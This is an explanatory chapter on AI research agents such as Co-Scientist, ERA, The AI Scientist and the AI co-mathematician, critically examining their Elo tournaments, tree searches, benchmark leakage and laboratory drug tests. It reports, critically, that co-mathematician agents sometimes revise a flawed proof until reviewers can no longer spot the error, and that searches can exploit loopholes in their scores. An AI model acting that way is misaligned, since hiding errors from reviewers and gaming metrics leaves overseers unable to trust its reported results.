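One sample goal in the preprint concerns amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The scientist asks for a new hypothesis about how phosphorylation of a nucleoporin might cause ALS, along with a detailed mechanism and a feasible experiment. Nucleoporins are proteins that form the pores in the membrane around a cell's nucleus, and phosphorylation is the attachment of phosphate groups. Other goals can run to tens of thousands of tokens or come with hundreds of papers.

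Co-Scientist first turns the goal into a research plan configuration, which lists the scientist's preferences, the constraints, and the criteria for judging hypotheses. For the ALS goal, these criteria are novelty and feasibility. By default, a hypothesis should also fit the goal and be plausible, testable, and safe to pursue. The later agents work from this configuration, so a mistake in it affects all their work. If it omits that a laboratory has no access to human tissue, the system may spend hours refining experiments the laboratory can't do.

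The Supervisor then creates a queue of tasks and assigns them to the specialised agents. Unlike Anthropic's workers, which run in rounds, these agents run asynchronously, so one can review a hypothesis while another is still searching the literature.

The Supervisor periodically calculates statistics, including how many hypotheses the system has generated, how many still need review, and how the tournament is progressing. It also compares the agents' success, for example whether new hypotheses do better than refined versions of old ones. It uses these figures to decide how often to call each agent. If refined hypotheses keep winning, the Supervisor can devote more computation to refinement. It can also resume from the persistent memory after a failure, and it decides when to stop.

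Co-Scientist's order of work is therefore less fixed than that of HuggingGPT, which follows four set stages. Its developers decided in advance which specialists it would have, whereas AOrchestra's orchestrator writes a new job description for every worker.

### Writing the first hypotheses

The Generation agent produces ideas in four ways. It can search the web, read and summarise the papers it finds, and build on the summary. It can also simulate a debate, writing the parts of several experts who criticise and refine an idea over multiple turns. A third method starts from intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if true, and combines them into a full hypothesis. Later in a run, the agent can review the existing hypotheses and try to propose new ones in areas they don't cover.

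Suppose the agent proposes that an overactive enzyme attaches too many phosphate groups to a nucleoporin, so the pore lets less of a protein called TDP-43 into the nucleus. TDP-43 then builds up outside the nucleus and forms clumps, as it does in most people with ALS. This hypothesis is invented, but it describes a chain of causes that an experiment could interrupt, as the scientist asked.

Co-Scientist's main tools are web search and retrieval. When the possible answers form a limited set, such as all approved drugs or all known receptors of one type, the agents can use open databases to limit the search to that set. The system can also search a scientist's private collection of papers and use results from specialised models such as AlphaFold. However, it relies largely on open-access literature, and Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss important earlier work. It is especially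 likely to miss failed experiments because researchers often don't publish them, so an idea can seem new even if several laboratories have already tried it without success.

### Six kinds of review

The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It can review a hypothesis in six ways, shown here with invented questions about the ALS example.

| Review | What the agent does | Example question |
|---|---|---|
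| Initial | Looks for obvious flaws, lack of novelty and safety problems, without using tools | Does the idea contradict basic cell biology? |
| Full | Searches for and reads relevant papers | Has anyone already proposed this mechanism? |
| Deep verification | Splits the hypothesis into assumptions and checks each separately | Do extra phosphate groups slow the import of TDP-43? |
| Observation | Looks for existing findings that the hypothesis might explain better than current theories | Does it explain why weakness often begins in one limb? |
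| Simulation | Goes through the mechanism or experiment in steps, looking for ways it could fail | Would the cell compensate for the slower import? |
| Tournament | Adapts reviews to recurring problems and match results | Have similar hypotheses lost because their experiments were impractical? |

The initial review saves computation by discarding poor ideas before the system runs searches on them. In deep verification, which is more demanding, the agent breaks each assumption into smaller ones and removes the surrounding context, so that the model evaluates each claim separately rather than as part of a persuasive story. It then decides whether a false assumption invalidates the hypothesis. For example, the ALS hypothesis fails if phosphate groups don't affect import at all. But if the proposed experiment uses the wrong antibody, the mechanism may still be right, and a later version can replace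 the antibody.

In the simulation review, the model writes out what it expects to happen. It doesn't solve equations for the movement of TDP-43, so this is not a simulation in the usual scientific sense. The review may reveal a missing step, but it can't show that a cell would behave as described.

The reviewer runs on the same model that wrote the hypothesis, so it is likely to miss that model's mistakes unless it finds a paper that corrects them.

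### One match in the tournament

The Ranking agent runs a tournament among hypotheses that pass review. Each starts with an Elo rating of 1200. The agent compares two hypotheses and picks the better one, and a formula then adjusts both ratings. For top-ranked hypotheses, the comparison is a simulated debate of several turns about novelty, correctness and testability. Gottweis and colleagues use the debate partly to reduce ordering bias, an LLM judge's tendency to favour an option because of its position in the prompt. Lower-ranked pairs get a single-turn comparison, which takes less computation.

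If hypotheses A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

After the match, A's new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and $K$ limits how far one match can move a rating. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose the invented ALS hypothesis enters at 1200 and meets one rated 1300. Its expected score is $1/(1 + 10^{0.25})$, or about 0.36. With $K = 32$, a value common in chess and assumed here, a win raises its rating by $32 \times (1 - 0.36)$, or about 20 points, to about 1220, and lowers its opponent's to about 1280. A loss would cut its rating by only about 12 points, because its lower rating already made a loss more likely.

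Comparing every pair of hypotheses would take too long, because a pool of 100 has 4,950 pairs and each new hypothesis adds at least 100 more. The Proximity agent calculates how similar the hypotheses are, given the research goal, and builds a graph of them. The Ranking agent uses the graph to prioritize matches between similar hypotheses, and it also prioritizes new and highly rated ones. The graph also helps the system remove duplicates and show the scientist a varied selection.

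Matching similar hypotheses can, however, make ratings hard to compare across topics. If hypotheses about nucleoporins are matched almost entirely with each other, and so are those about inflammation, a hypothesis rated 1350 might only be the best of a weak group. Enough matches between groups would correct this, provided the judge's choices are consistent. If it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, no single scale, including Elo, can represent its choices.

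A 100-point lead in the ratings implies that the judge should prefer the higher-rated hypothesis about 64% of the time. That figure is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, because both hypotheses in a match could be false, or both could describe part of the same disease.

### Why new versions never replace old ones

The Evolution agent works mainly on highly rated hypotheses. It can look for weak points and search for papers that fill gaps in the reasoning. It can also make an experiment more practical, simplify an idea, combine the best parts of several ideas, or use existing ideas as inspiration for a quite different one. In the ALS example, it might replace an experiment on human nerve tissue with one on nerve cells grown from stem cells.

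Each revised hypothesis enters the tournament as a new hypothesis, and the original stays in the pool unchanged, so the system doesn't lose a good idea to a bad revision. A model asked to improve a hypothesis will usually produce something that looks better, but it may have dropped an essential condition or added a false detail. The revision's rating depends on how it performs in the tournament. This protection is limited by the quality of the judging, since a revision with an attractive but false detail may well win.

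Scientists can enter their own hypotheses in the same tournament to test them against the system's proposals, although the result is still the model's assessment.

### Feedback without retraining

The Meta-review agent reads the reviews and debates, summarises common patterns, including recurring problems, and writes feedback for the other agents. The system appends this feedback to their prompts in the next round.

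Suppose many of the ALS hypotheses lose because their experiments need tissue that laboratories can't easily get. The feedback might then include an instruction to propose experiments on cells that laboratories can grow. With this instruction in their prompts, the Generation agent is more likely to propose a feasible experiment, and the Reflection agent is more likely to check for one. Unlike in ToolOrchestra, the model's parameters don't change, so the effect lasts only as long as the instruction stays in the prompt.

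This method is quick and takes little compute, and a scientist can read exactly what the system has "learned". It needs a context window long enough to hold the feedback, the papers and earlier hypotheses, and a model that follows the feedback consistently. It can also spread errors. If the reviews wrongly describe a type of experiment as impossible, the feedback will discourage every agent from considering it.

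The Meta-review agent also combines the top-ranked hypotheses and their reviews into a final research overview for the scientist, with areas to explore and suggested experiments. It can write this in the format of a grant application and suggest researchers to contact, based on the papers the system has read. The scientist will therefore tend to see the ideas that the judge ranked highest, so it matters a great deal whether those rankings reflect the quality of the hypotheses.

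### Do higher ratings go with correct answers?

Gottweis and colleagues used the science questions of GPQA Diamond to test whether answers with higher Elo ratings were more often correct. Co-Scientist produced several answers to each question and rated them in its tournament. The team then grouped the answers by rating and calculated the share of correct answers in each group. Answers with higher ratings were correct more often, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

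This is the preprint's best evidence that the rating measures more than the judge's preferences, because the correct answers come from outside the system. With 198 questions, the uncertainty is about 6 percentage points either way. The figure alone doesn't show how much the tournament contributed, since the underlying model would get many of the questions right on its first attempt. A majority vote over the same answers would be a useful comparison, because that method beat debate in Choi and colleagues' test.

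Answering GPQA questions also differs from proposing a hypothesis. Each question has a known answer among four choices, and a model can often recognise a wrong choice from facts in its training data. Nobody knows yet which nucleoporin hypothesis is right, if any is. A judge that answers difficult exam questions well may still be poor at telling a true new mechanism from a plausible false one.

### Ratings that rise with computation

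Gottweis and colleagues next analyzed 203 research goals that people had entered into the system. They divided the run for each goal into ten periods and looked at the highest rating and the average of the ten highest in each period. Both measures rose over time, which they take as evidence that more test-time compute leads to better hypotheses.

The result shows that the process works as designed, in that later hypotheses win more of the judge's comparisons. It is much weaker evidence that they are better science, because the same tournament both selects the hypotheses and scores them. Later hypotheses also benefited from feedback on why earlier ones had won or lost, which would probably raise their scores whether or not the feedback was right.

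The way Elo ratings are calculated also makes them a poor measure of whether hypotheses are improving. Each match only moves points from one hypothesis to another, and every newcomer starts at 1200, so if no hypothesis leaves the pool, the average rating stays at 1200 however good or bad the ideas become. The highest rating can rise simply because the leader has played more matches, so even a fixed pool of ideas would show a rising maximum during the tournament. With $K = 32$, a hypothesis that starts at 1200 needs eight straight wins over opponents rated 1200 to pass 1300. A fair test would have a judge outside the system compare early hypotheses with late ones, without knowing which were which.

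### Fifteen goals from experts

Seven biomedical experts wrote 15 difficult research goals and gave their own best guesses at the answers. Gottweis and colleagues used the Elo rating to compare Co-Scientist's hypotheses with those guesses and with the output of other models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini-high, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Gemini 2.0. As Co-Scientist spent more time on the goals, its ratings passed those of the other models and the experts' guesses. The team saw no sign that the improvement was levelling off.

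Co-Scientist had an advantage in this comparison because it had repeatedly revised its hypotheses to win comparisons of this kind, while the other models had no access to the judge's feedback. The judge was also a Gemini model. If it favours detailed answers, a hypothesis elaborated over many rounds will beat an expert's short note even if the expert is right. The comparison can show that Co-Scientist is better than the others at satisfying its own criteria, but not that it is better than a human expert at finding the cause of a disease.

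Even on this measure, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 came close, with much less computation and time. This is a reason to doubt that Co-Scientist's results come from its architecture, since a newer single model may provide much of the benefit without the extra computation. All the models in this comparison are now old, as is the Gemini 2.0 version of Co-Scientist, so the ratings can't be used to predict how a current system would compare with a current model.

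### What the experts preferred

For 11 of the 15 goals, experts ranked the results of Co-Scientist and three other models, with 1 as the best, and rated their novelty and impact from 1 to 5. Co-Scientist averaged 2.36 for rank, 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues report that the experts preferred its output to the other models' and that these preferences appeared to agree with the Elo ratings.

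This test avoids the main weakness of the previous two, because people made the judgements. But the experts preferred Co-Scientist only very slightly. Ranking four systems at random would give an average rank of 2.5. Over 11 goals, Co-Scientist's average of 2.36 means that its ranks added up to 26, compared with an expected 27.5. Random rankings would usually differ from the expected total by more than that. The impact rating is close to the middle of the scale.

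Experts can also judge only how promising an idea looks. They know their field better than the model does, and their ratings are useful to a scientist choosing an experiment, but an idea they rate highly may still fail in the laboratory or prove impossible to carry out.

### Optimising against a judge

These weaknesses all arise because Co-Scientist's tournament optimises hypotheses against an LLM judge. The system generates many candidates, keeps developing those the judge rates highly, and gives the generating agents feedback on what earned those ratings. This process finds good hypotheses if the judge recognises them, but it also favours hypotheses with traits that the judge wrongly rewards.

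Suppose each hypothesis's score is its true quality plus the judge's error, and the two are independent and vary equally. The top-scoring hypothesis out of 100 will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in quality, compared with 2.5 if the judge made no errors. Choosing by score is still much better than choosing at random, but half of the winner's lead in score comes from error, so the top hypothesis is usually less good than it looks. More matches can average out a judge's random errors, but not a consistent bias, such as a preference for fashionable mechanisms. Feedback may make that bias worse by steering the next round of hypotheses toward what the judge prefers.

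The other part of the objection is that Co-Scientist has no probabilities over mechanisms. It doesn't calculate how likely a set of measurements would be if each hypothesis were true, so it has no formal way to update its beliefs when a result comes in. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, describes a system that does. It represents each hypothesis $m$ as a mathematical model that predicts measurements, and after seeing data $D$ it uses Bayes' rule to weight the candidates:

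$$p(m \mid D) \propto p(m)\,p(D \mid m).$$

The term $p(D \mid m)$ averages a model's fit to the data over all the parameter values allowed beforehand. A model flexible enough to fit almost anything therefore scores lower than one whose narrow prediction matches the data. In Co-Scientist, a vague hypothesis loses only if the judge objects to its vagueness.

Murphy's agent also uses the probabilities to choose the experiment whose result should reveal most about which model is right. For instance, two laws for the speed of an enzyme reaction may predict nearly the same speed when there is little starting material but different speeds when there is plenty, because one levels off and the other keeps rising. An experiment at a low concentration would then be nearly useless for deciding between them, however feasible it was. The agent uses the language model only to propose new models when the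 current ones predict badly.

Murphy tested the agent partly on simulated enzyme reactions with seven adjustable inputs, including temperature and acidity. Three illustrative cases compared the agent with a rival method after 15 experiments, where a prediction error of 0.05 or less counted as a pass. Both methods passed on the simplest law. On a more complex one, the agent passed with an error of 0.033 and the rival failed with 0.750. On the third, the agent failed with 0.115 and the rival passed with 0.018. Probabilities do not guarantee the right answer, since they apply only to the models someone has proposed.

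This approach can't readily replace Co-Scientist's tournament because it needs hypotheses written as equations or programs, and experiments whose results it can feed back. The ALS hypothesis is a paragraph of text that doesn't specify how much TDP-43 should remain in the nucleus after a given dose of an enzyme inhibitor. A language model could assign the hypothesis a probability, but that would be another judgment by the same model that ranks the hypotheses. A scientist could partly address this by requiring each top hypothesis to include a measurable prediction that its closest rival does not share.

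Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the Elo rating is an automatic evaluation that doesn't rest on independent ground truth, and they call for more objective measures and larger studies with experts. They can defend the rating by pointing to its agreement with correct answers on GPQA and to the experts' ratings, but their main answer is to test selected hypotheses in the laboratory. On that view, the tournament only has to produce a good shortlist, because researchers rely on experiments to establish which hypotheses are true. This is a reasonable defence of using the tournament as a filter, but it doesn't support treating a rising rating as scientific progress.

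Google's later paper *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., 2026) extends Co-Scientist from proposing hypotheses to helping test them, so that laboratory and computational results can correct the judge.

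## Research agents that search against an automatic score

For some research problems, an ordinary program can score an answer, so the system doesn't need a language model to judge it. The program can compare a disease forecast with the admissions that hospitals later reported, or a formula with a numerical calculation. These checks are often quick enough for a system to try hundreds of answers and build on the best ones.

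In the basic loop, a language model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and calculates a score. The software stores the program with its score, picks one of the stored programs, and prompts the model with that program and its score to write a new version. When the budget runs out, the software returns the highest-scoring program. In mathematics, the model can write proof steps instead of programs, and a proof checker can replace the score. Under Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents, this loop is a workflow because fixed code, not the model, determines the next step.

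### How ERA chooses what to rewrite

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system that runs this loop on scientific software. *Nature* published the paper on 19 May 2026. The same day, *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) announced a prototype for selected testers.

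ERA arranges its programs in a tree, with each new version attached to the program it came from. Always rewriting the best program could leave the search stuck, so ERA also favours programs it has rarely built on. It next rewrites the program $u$ with the highest value of

$$\text{rank}(u) + c\,\frac{1}{|T|}\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + V(u)}.$$

Here $\text{rank}(u)$ depends on where program $u$ ranks by score, and $|T|$ is the number of programs in the tree. $V(u)$ is one plus the number of descendants of $u$, $N$ is the sum of $V$ over the tree, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. The team found that $c = 1$ works well.

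The table shows an invented tree of four programs. A is a rewrite of the starting program, and B and C are rewrites of A. Ranks run from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best.

| Program | Descendants | Rank | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 1.19 |
| B | 0 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 1.04 |
| C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

ERA rewrites A. If that version and the next one both score below B, A's total drops to 1.11 while B's rises to 1.12. ERA then rewrites B, although A still has the best score. This lets it return to any program in the tree when a line of work stops improving.

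### Forty methods for single-cell data

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes are active in individual cells. Differences in equipment and procedure between laboratories leave traces in the data, called batch effects. Batch integration software tries to remove these effects without erasing real differences between cells. Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on OpenProblems, a public benchmark for this task with six datasets and 13 metrics. Each search made 500 attempts and took about seven hours.

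They ran ERA with ideas from several sources, adding a description of each idea to the prompt.

| Source of the idea | Methods tried | Methods that beat every published one |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods, plus one run with no idea supplied | 11 | 6 |
| Pairs of those methods combined | 55 | 29 |
| Gemini Deep Research, a literature-search agent | 9 | 4 |
| Co-Scientist | 12 | 1 |

The best program scored 14% higher than ComBat, the best published method. It started from BBKNN, which links each cell to its most similar cells in every batch. At attempt 429, the model added a step that corrects the data with ComBat before BBKNN looks for similar cells. The team then made the same change by hand to the published version of BBKNN, which also improved.

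Only one of Co-Scientist's ideas beat the published methods. Twelve ideas on one problem are too few to show how good its hypotheses are, but these scores come from measurements outside the system, unlike its Elo ratings.

The referees disagreed about how much the results mean. In Nature's *Peer Review File* (2026), one objects that the winning program combines two existing methods and that most of the gains are minimal. The referee adds that the benchmark's cell types come partly from other models, and that removing differences between patients may remove real biological variation. These are faults in the benchmark, but they matter for ERA because it optimises whatever the benchmark measures.

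### Tree search, repeated sampling and evolution

To test whether ERA's advantage comes just from making many attempts, Aygün and colleagues compared a search of 128 attempts with the best of 1,000 separate attempts by the same model.

| Model | Batch integration, separate attempts | Batch integration, ERA | Flu forecast error, separate attempts | Flu forecast error, ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.631 | 0.655 | 106.6 | 93.1 |
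| Mistral Medium | 0.613 | 0.633 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.650 | 0.658 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.674 | 0.667 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.646 | 0.664 | 92.4 | 72.7 |

ERA did better in nine of the ten comparisons, but its two leads with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its loss with GPT-5 are smaller than the usual variation between runs. Progress in models has not yet made the search redundant, since the largest gain in forecasting came with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the test. Aygün and colleagues expect better models to make the search unnecessary on tasks that are hard today.

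AlphaEvolve, which a separate group at Google DeepMind developed mainly for mathematics, uses an evolutionary algorithm instead. The algorithm keeps a population of programs, picks high-scoring ones as parents, has a language model alter or combine them, and adds the best new versions to the population. ERA's developers told the referees that evolutionary systems typically discard programs that don't survive a round, whereas ERA keeps them all. This difference matters less for AlphaEvolve, which also stores earlier programs in a database. When a referee asked for a direct comparison, ERA's developers replied that the two systems were "largely similar" in internal tests, but they did not publish the results.

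### Selection inflation

Any system that keeps the best of many noisy scores will tend to overstate how good its choice is. Suppose 1,000 programs are equally good, and each measured score has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The expected error of the highest score among $n$ programs is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx,$$

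where $\varphi$ is the density of the normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. For 10 programs this gives about 1.5 points, for 100 about 2.5, and for 1,000 about 3.2. The winner therefore appears 3.2 points better than the others when it is no better at all.

As with Co-Scientist's top-rated hypotheses, real differences in quality make luck a smaller part of the winner's lead but don't remove it.

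This calculation only approximates a tree search. Related programs tested on the same data share much of their error, which reduces the inflation. But the system keeps building on its highest-scoring programs, so over hundreds of rounds it can adapt to accidental features of the data, which separate attempts cannot do.

The usual remedy is to score the winner once on held-out data, which the search never uses. This score is unbiased because the winner's earlier luck doesn't carry over. But if researchers score 50 finalists on the held-out data and report the best result, it is inflated again, by about 2.2 points if the programs are equally good.

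In the single-cell study, Aygün and colleagues used 20,000 cells for the search and another 20,000 to choose among repeated runs, then tested the chosen programs on the benchmark's 1.7 million cells. The 14% lead still comes from the highest of 87 results on that benchmark, so it is probably a little too high. But repeated runs typically differ by only about 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the lead.

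### When the held-out data leaks

ERA's COVID-19 study also used held-out data, but in a way that gave ERA an unfair advantage. The study forecast hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three. For each period of the 2024/25 season, ERA searched for a model, chose one by its performance over the preceding six weeks, and used it to forecast the weeks that followed. The score penalises inaccurate forecasts and badly judged uncertainty, so lower is better. ERA averaged 25.9, compared with 29.1 for the ensemble run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which combines many expert teams' forecasts.

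ERA's developers ran this test after the season, with data as it stood on 1 May 2025. Hospitals often report late or correct their figures, so the teams behind the CDC ensemble had worked from less accurate numbers. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the forecasts by how much the most recent figure available at the time was later revised.

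| Later change in the latest figure | Share of forecasts (%) | ERA's error relative to the CDC ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20 | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21 | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20 | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22 | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18 | 0.69 |

Where the figures hardly changed, ERA was no better than the ensemble. The nine state-week combinations with the largest corrections, out of 1,430, account for 20% of its total lead. Bracher and Funk attribute virtually the whole 11% improvement to the leak. This slightly overstates the evidence, since ERA also led by 8% where the latest figure changed by only 1–5%. But the table covers only changes to the latest figure, and corrections to earlier weeks could also have helped ERA.

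Aygün and colleagues also report that 14 forecasting strategies beat the ensemble, but that comparison covers only three weeks in April 2025. One of *Nature*'s referees noticed that the ensemble beat ERA's own season-long model over the same weeks. A ranking from so short a period is weak evidence of which strategy is best.

A forecast submitted before the outcome occurs can't benefit from later corrections. According to Google Research (2026), its weekly forecasts for the 2025/26 season were at or near the top of public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. A consultant to the project runs those leaderboards, but Bracher and Funk, who have no stake in ERA, also find the real-time results convincing. By then the method had changed considerably and combined several models instead of choosing one, so the later success does not validate the 11% figure.

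### Exploiting a flaw in the score

Held-out data corrects for luck, but it doesn't help when the score rewards the wrong thing. In batch integration, a program that gave every cell identical coordinates would mix the batches perfectly but erase all biological differences between cells. OpenProblems therefore also measures how well a method preserves those differences. A program could still cheat if it had access to the cell-type labels that some of those metrics use. Aygün and colleagues excluded one published method, scANVI, from their comparison because it trains on such labels.

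A search can find a loophole in its score by accident. If one program in a thousand happens to use the loophole, it gets a high score and the system builds on it. The loophole will also raise scores on new data if the scoring method is the same, so someone has to read the winning code or test it with a different measure. One referee asked for plots of the COVID-19 forecasts because a model can sometimes score well by confidently predicting a low, constant number.

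Some scores are harder to exploit. Google Research used ERA with Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer, to find formulas for the energy that cosmic strings would radiate as gravitational waves. Cosmic strings are hypothetical defects left over from the early universe. The score measured how closely a formula matched numerical calculations for randomly chosen parameters, so a wrong formula would be unlikely to score well.

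The developers cite this work in reply to a referee who objected that five of ERA's six tasks were prediction problems and so showed good engineering rather than scientific discovery. The referee still recommended against publication after the revision. The cosmic-string result addresses part of the objection, but people had to choose the question and invent a score for it, and many research questions have no such score.

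### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist applies the search to whole experiments. The 2024 version, by Lu and colleagues, modified code templates that people had written for each topic. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and Hu, 2025) removed the templates and added a tree search in which each node is an experiment with its code and results. The system repairs experiments that crash and extends promising ones. It then writes a paper, and a model that can read images checks the figures.

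An open research topic rarely has a single score that ranks every experiment, so the search relies partly on an LLM judge to choose which experiments to extend. Co-Scientist's tournament also uses an LLM judge.

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. One received scores high enough for acceptance. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. The team withdrew the successful paper before publication, as agreed with the organisers in advance.

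The team tailored the system to the workshop, read many of the system's papers to pick the three, and checked their code, so one success in three is not the system's success rate. This is the selection problem again, with people choosing the papers. Workshops also accept a larger share of submissions than the main conference, and acceptance shows that a paper persuaded its reviewers, not that its findings are correct.

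### The AI co-mathematician

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that combines automatic checks with model judgement. A project coordinator agrees on a question and goals with a mathematician, then starts several lines of work in parallel. Each line of work has its own coordinator, which can create workers to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. They share a file system that also preserves failed attempts. Code has to pass its tests, and reviewing agents have to approve both the code and the final report.

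The proofs are in ordinary mathematical language, so no proof checker confirms them. Zheng and colleagues report that an agent that can't fix an argument sometimes revises it until the reviewers can no longer find the error. At other times the agents never agree, and their reasoning gets worse with each round.

A flawed proof can still be useful to an expert. Marc Lackenby, a mathematician, asked the system whether every finite group has a "just finite" presentation, a finite list of generators and relations that would describe an infinite group if any one relation were missing. The system produced a proof, and a reviewing agent found a gap in it. Lackenby recognised the value of the proof's strategy and saw how to fill the gap, which showed that the answer is yes.

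Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the system on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) notes that OpenAI funded the benchmark. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, without the developers seeing them, and allowed up to 48 hours for each. The co-mathematician solved 23 of 48, or 48%, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it mainly runs on. It solved three problems that no previously tested system had solved, but failed on two that at least one earlier system had solved.

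Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel work, reviews and tools for the improvement, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of extra computation. Epoch AI's standard test limits tokens, while the co-mathematician had no limit on tokens or model calls and could use Gemini Deep Think for proofs. A fairer test would give Gemini Deep Think the same budget for repeated attempts. The benchmark also checks only final answers, so it can't measure the value of an unfinished proof like the one that helped Lackenby.

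## How hypotheses are tested in the laboratory

A program can score a forecast in seconds, but testing whether a drug kills leukaemia cells requires someone to grow the cells, add the drug and measure what happens. Preparing the cells can take longer than the test. Annalisa Pawlosky of Google said at a 2025 company event, covered by R&D World, that ALS researchers need about three months to turn patients' cells into motor neurons and another eight to twelve weeks to age them. At that pace, a laboratory can test only a few of the hypotheses that a system generates.

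The table compares three systems by who picks those few, who runs the experiments, and what the system receives afterwards.

| System | Who chooses what to test | Who runs the experiments | What goes back to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Experts, from the system's top-ranked proposals | Scientists | Nothing in the published tests |
| Robin | People, who take the candidates that the system ranks highest | Scientists | The raw data, which the system analyses before it proposes more drugs |
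| Chalmers yeast system | The system, within priorities that people set | A laboratory robot | The results, which the system uses to revise its hypotheses |

If experts pick five proposals out of thirty and three of them work, the success partly reflects the experts' judgement.

### Leukaemia drugs that experts picked from a list

In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) first used the system to look for new uses for existing drugs. Doctors already know a good deal about the safety of such drugs, which can shorten development. The team limited the search to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, then focused on acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer.

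Oncologists read the 30 top-ranked proposals for AML and chose five drugs, preferring those that act on several disease pathways. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in culture. The other two were pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate.

With so few drugs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The rate to expect without Co-Scientist is also unclear, because many drugs harm cancer cells in a dish at some concentration. A controlled test would include drugs drawn at random from the same list and drugs that oncologists chose without the system. If the true success rates were 60% for the system and 30% for the comparison group, researchers would need about 42 drugs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

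The successes also differ in how useful they are. Cerivastatin is a cholesterol drug that Bayer withdrew in 2001 after patients died from muscle damage, so its safety record counts against it.

Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, had an IC50 as low as 2 nanomolar (nM) in three of the four leukaemia cell lines. The IC50 is the concentration that halves the cells' growth, so a lower figure means a more potent drug. But binimetinib had already shown limited benefit when given alone in a phase II trial of heavily treated AML patients with RAS gene mutations. Co-Scientist suggested giving it as part of the first treatment instead, without genetic testing.

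That is a reasonable response to the trial, but it conflicts with another of the system's suggestions. When Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist analyse clinical factors such as patients' age, risk group and other medicines, it identified frail, heavily treated patients as a good match for binimetinib, on the grounds that the drug avoids a dangerous interaction with common antifungal medicines. The researchers count this as a success, although the trial's disappointing results were in heavily treated patients.

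### Drugs with no earlier leukaemia data

The team then asked for candidates that had no published laboratory evidence against AML. The system had no expert feedback or outside data on gene dependence during this run, but experts again reviewed its list and chose three candidates to test. Only KIRA6 clearly inhibited leukaemia cells. It blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress. Other researchers had already explored IRE1α as a target in AML, though not with this compound, and Co-Scientist's own review rated the idea moderately novel.

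| Cells | IC50 of KIRA6 (nM) | Compared with the control cells |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 | 18 times as sensitive |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 | 1.25 times as sensitive |
| TK6 (control, not leukaemia) | 180 | – |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 | About a fifth as sensitive |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 | About a tenth as sensitive |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control cells as a possible margin of safety. In two of the four leukaemia lines, however, a dose that halved the cancer's growth would harm the control cells more. The team suggests that KIRA6 may work best against primitive, stem-like forms of the disease, which KG-1a represents, but one cell line isn't enough to confirm this. The next step would be to test other stem-like leukaemias, as well as healthy bone marrow, which a leukaemia drug has to spare.

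KIRA6 is also a laboratory compound and not an approved medicine, so it lacks the safety record that makes repurposing attractive.

The other two drugs, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had limited effect on MOLM-13 cells. These cells were also the least sensitive to KIRA6, so the result doesn't rule out an effect on other leukaemias.

### Combinations of drugs

Doctors often treat leukaemia with several drugs at once, and there are far too many possible combinations to test them all. A list of 2,300 drugs contains about 2.6 million pairs and 2 billion sets of three. Choosing a few promising combinations from the literature could save a great deal of work.

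To decide whether two drugs do more together than expected, researchers need a definition of "expected". One that Gottweis and colleagues used is Bliss independence. If one drug alone stops a share $a$ of growth and another a share $b$, and they act independently, together they should stop

$$a + b - ab.$$

Two drugs that separately stop 40% and 50% of growth should together stop 70% if they act independently. If the measured figure is 85%, the drugs are synergistic, and if it is 60%, they are antagonistic, meaning they partly work against each other.

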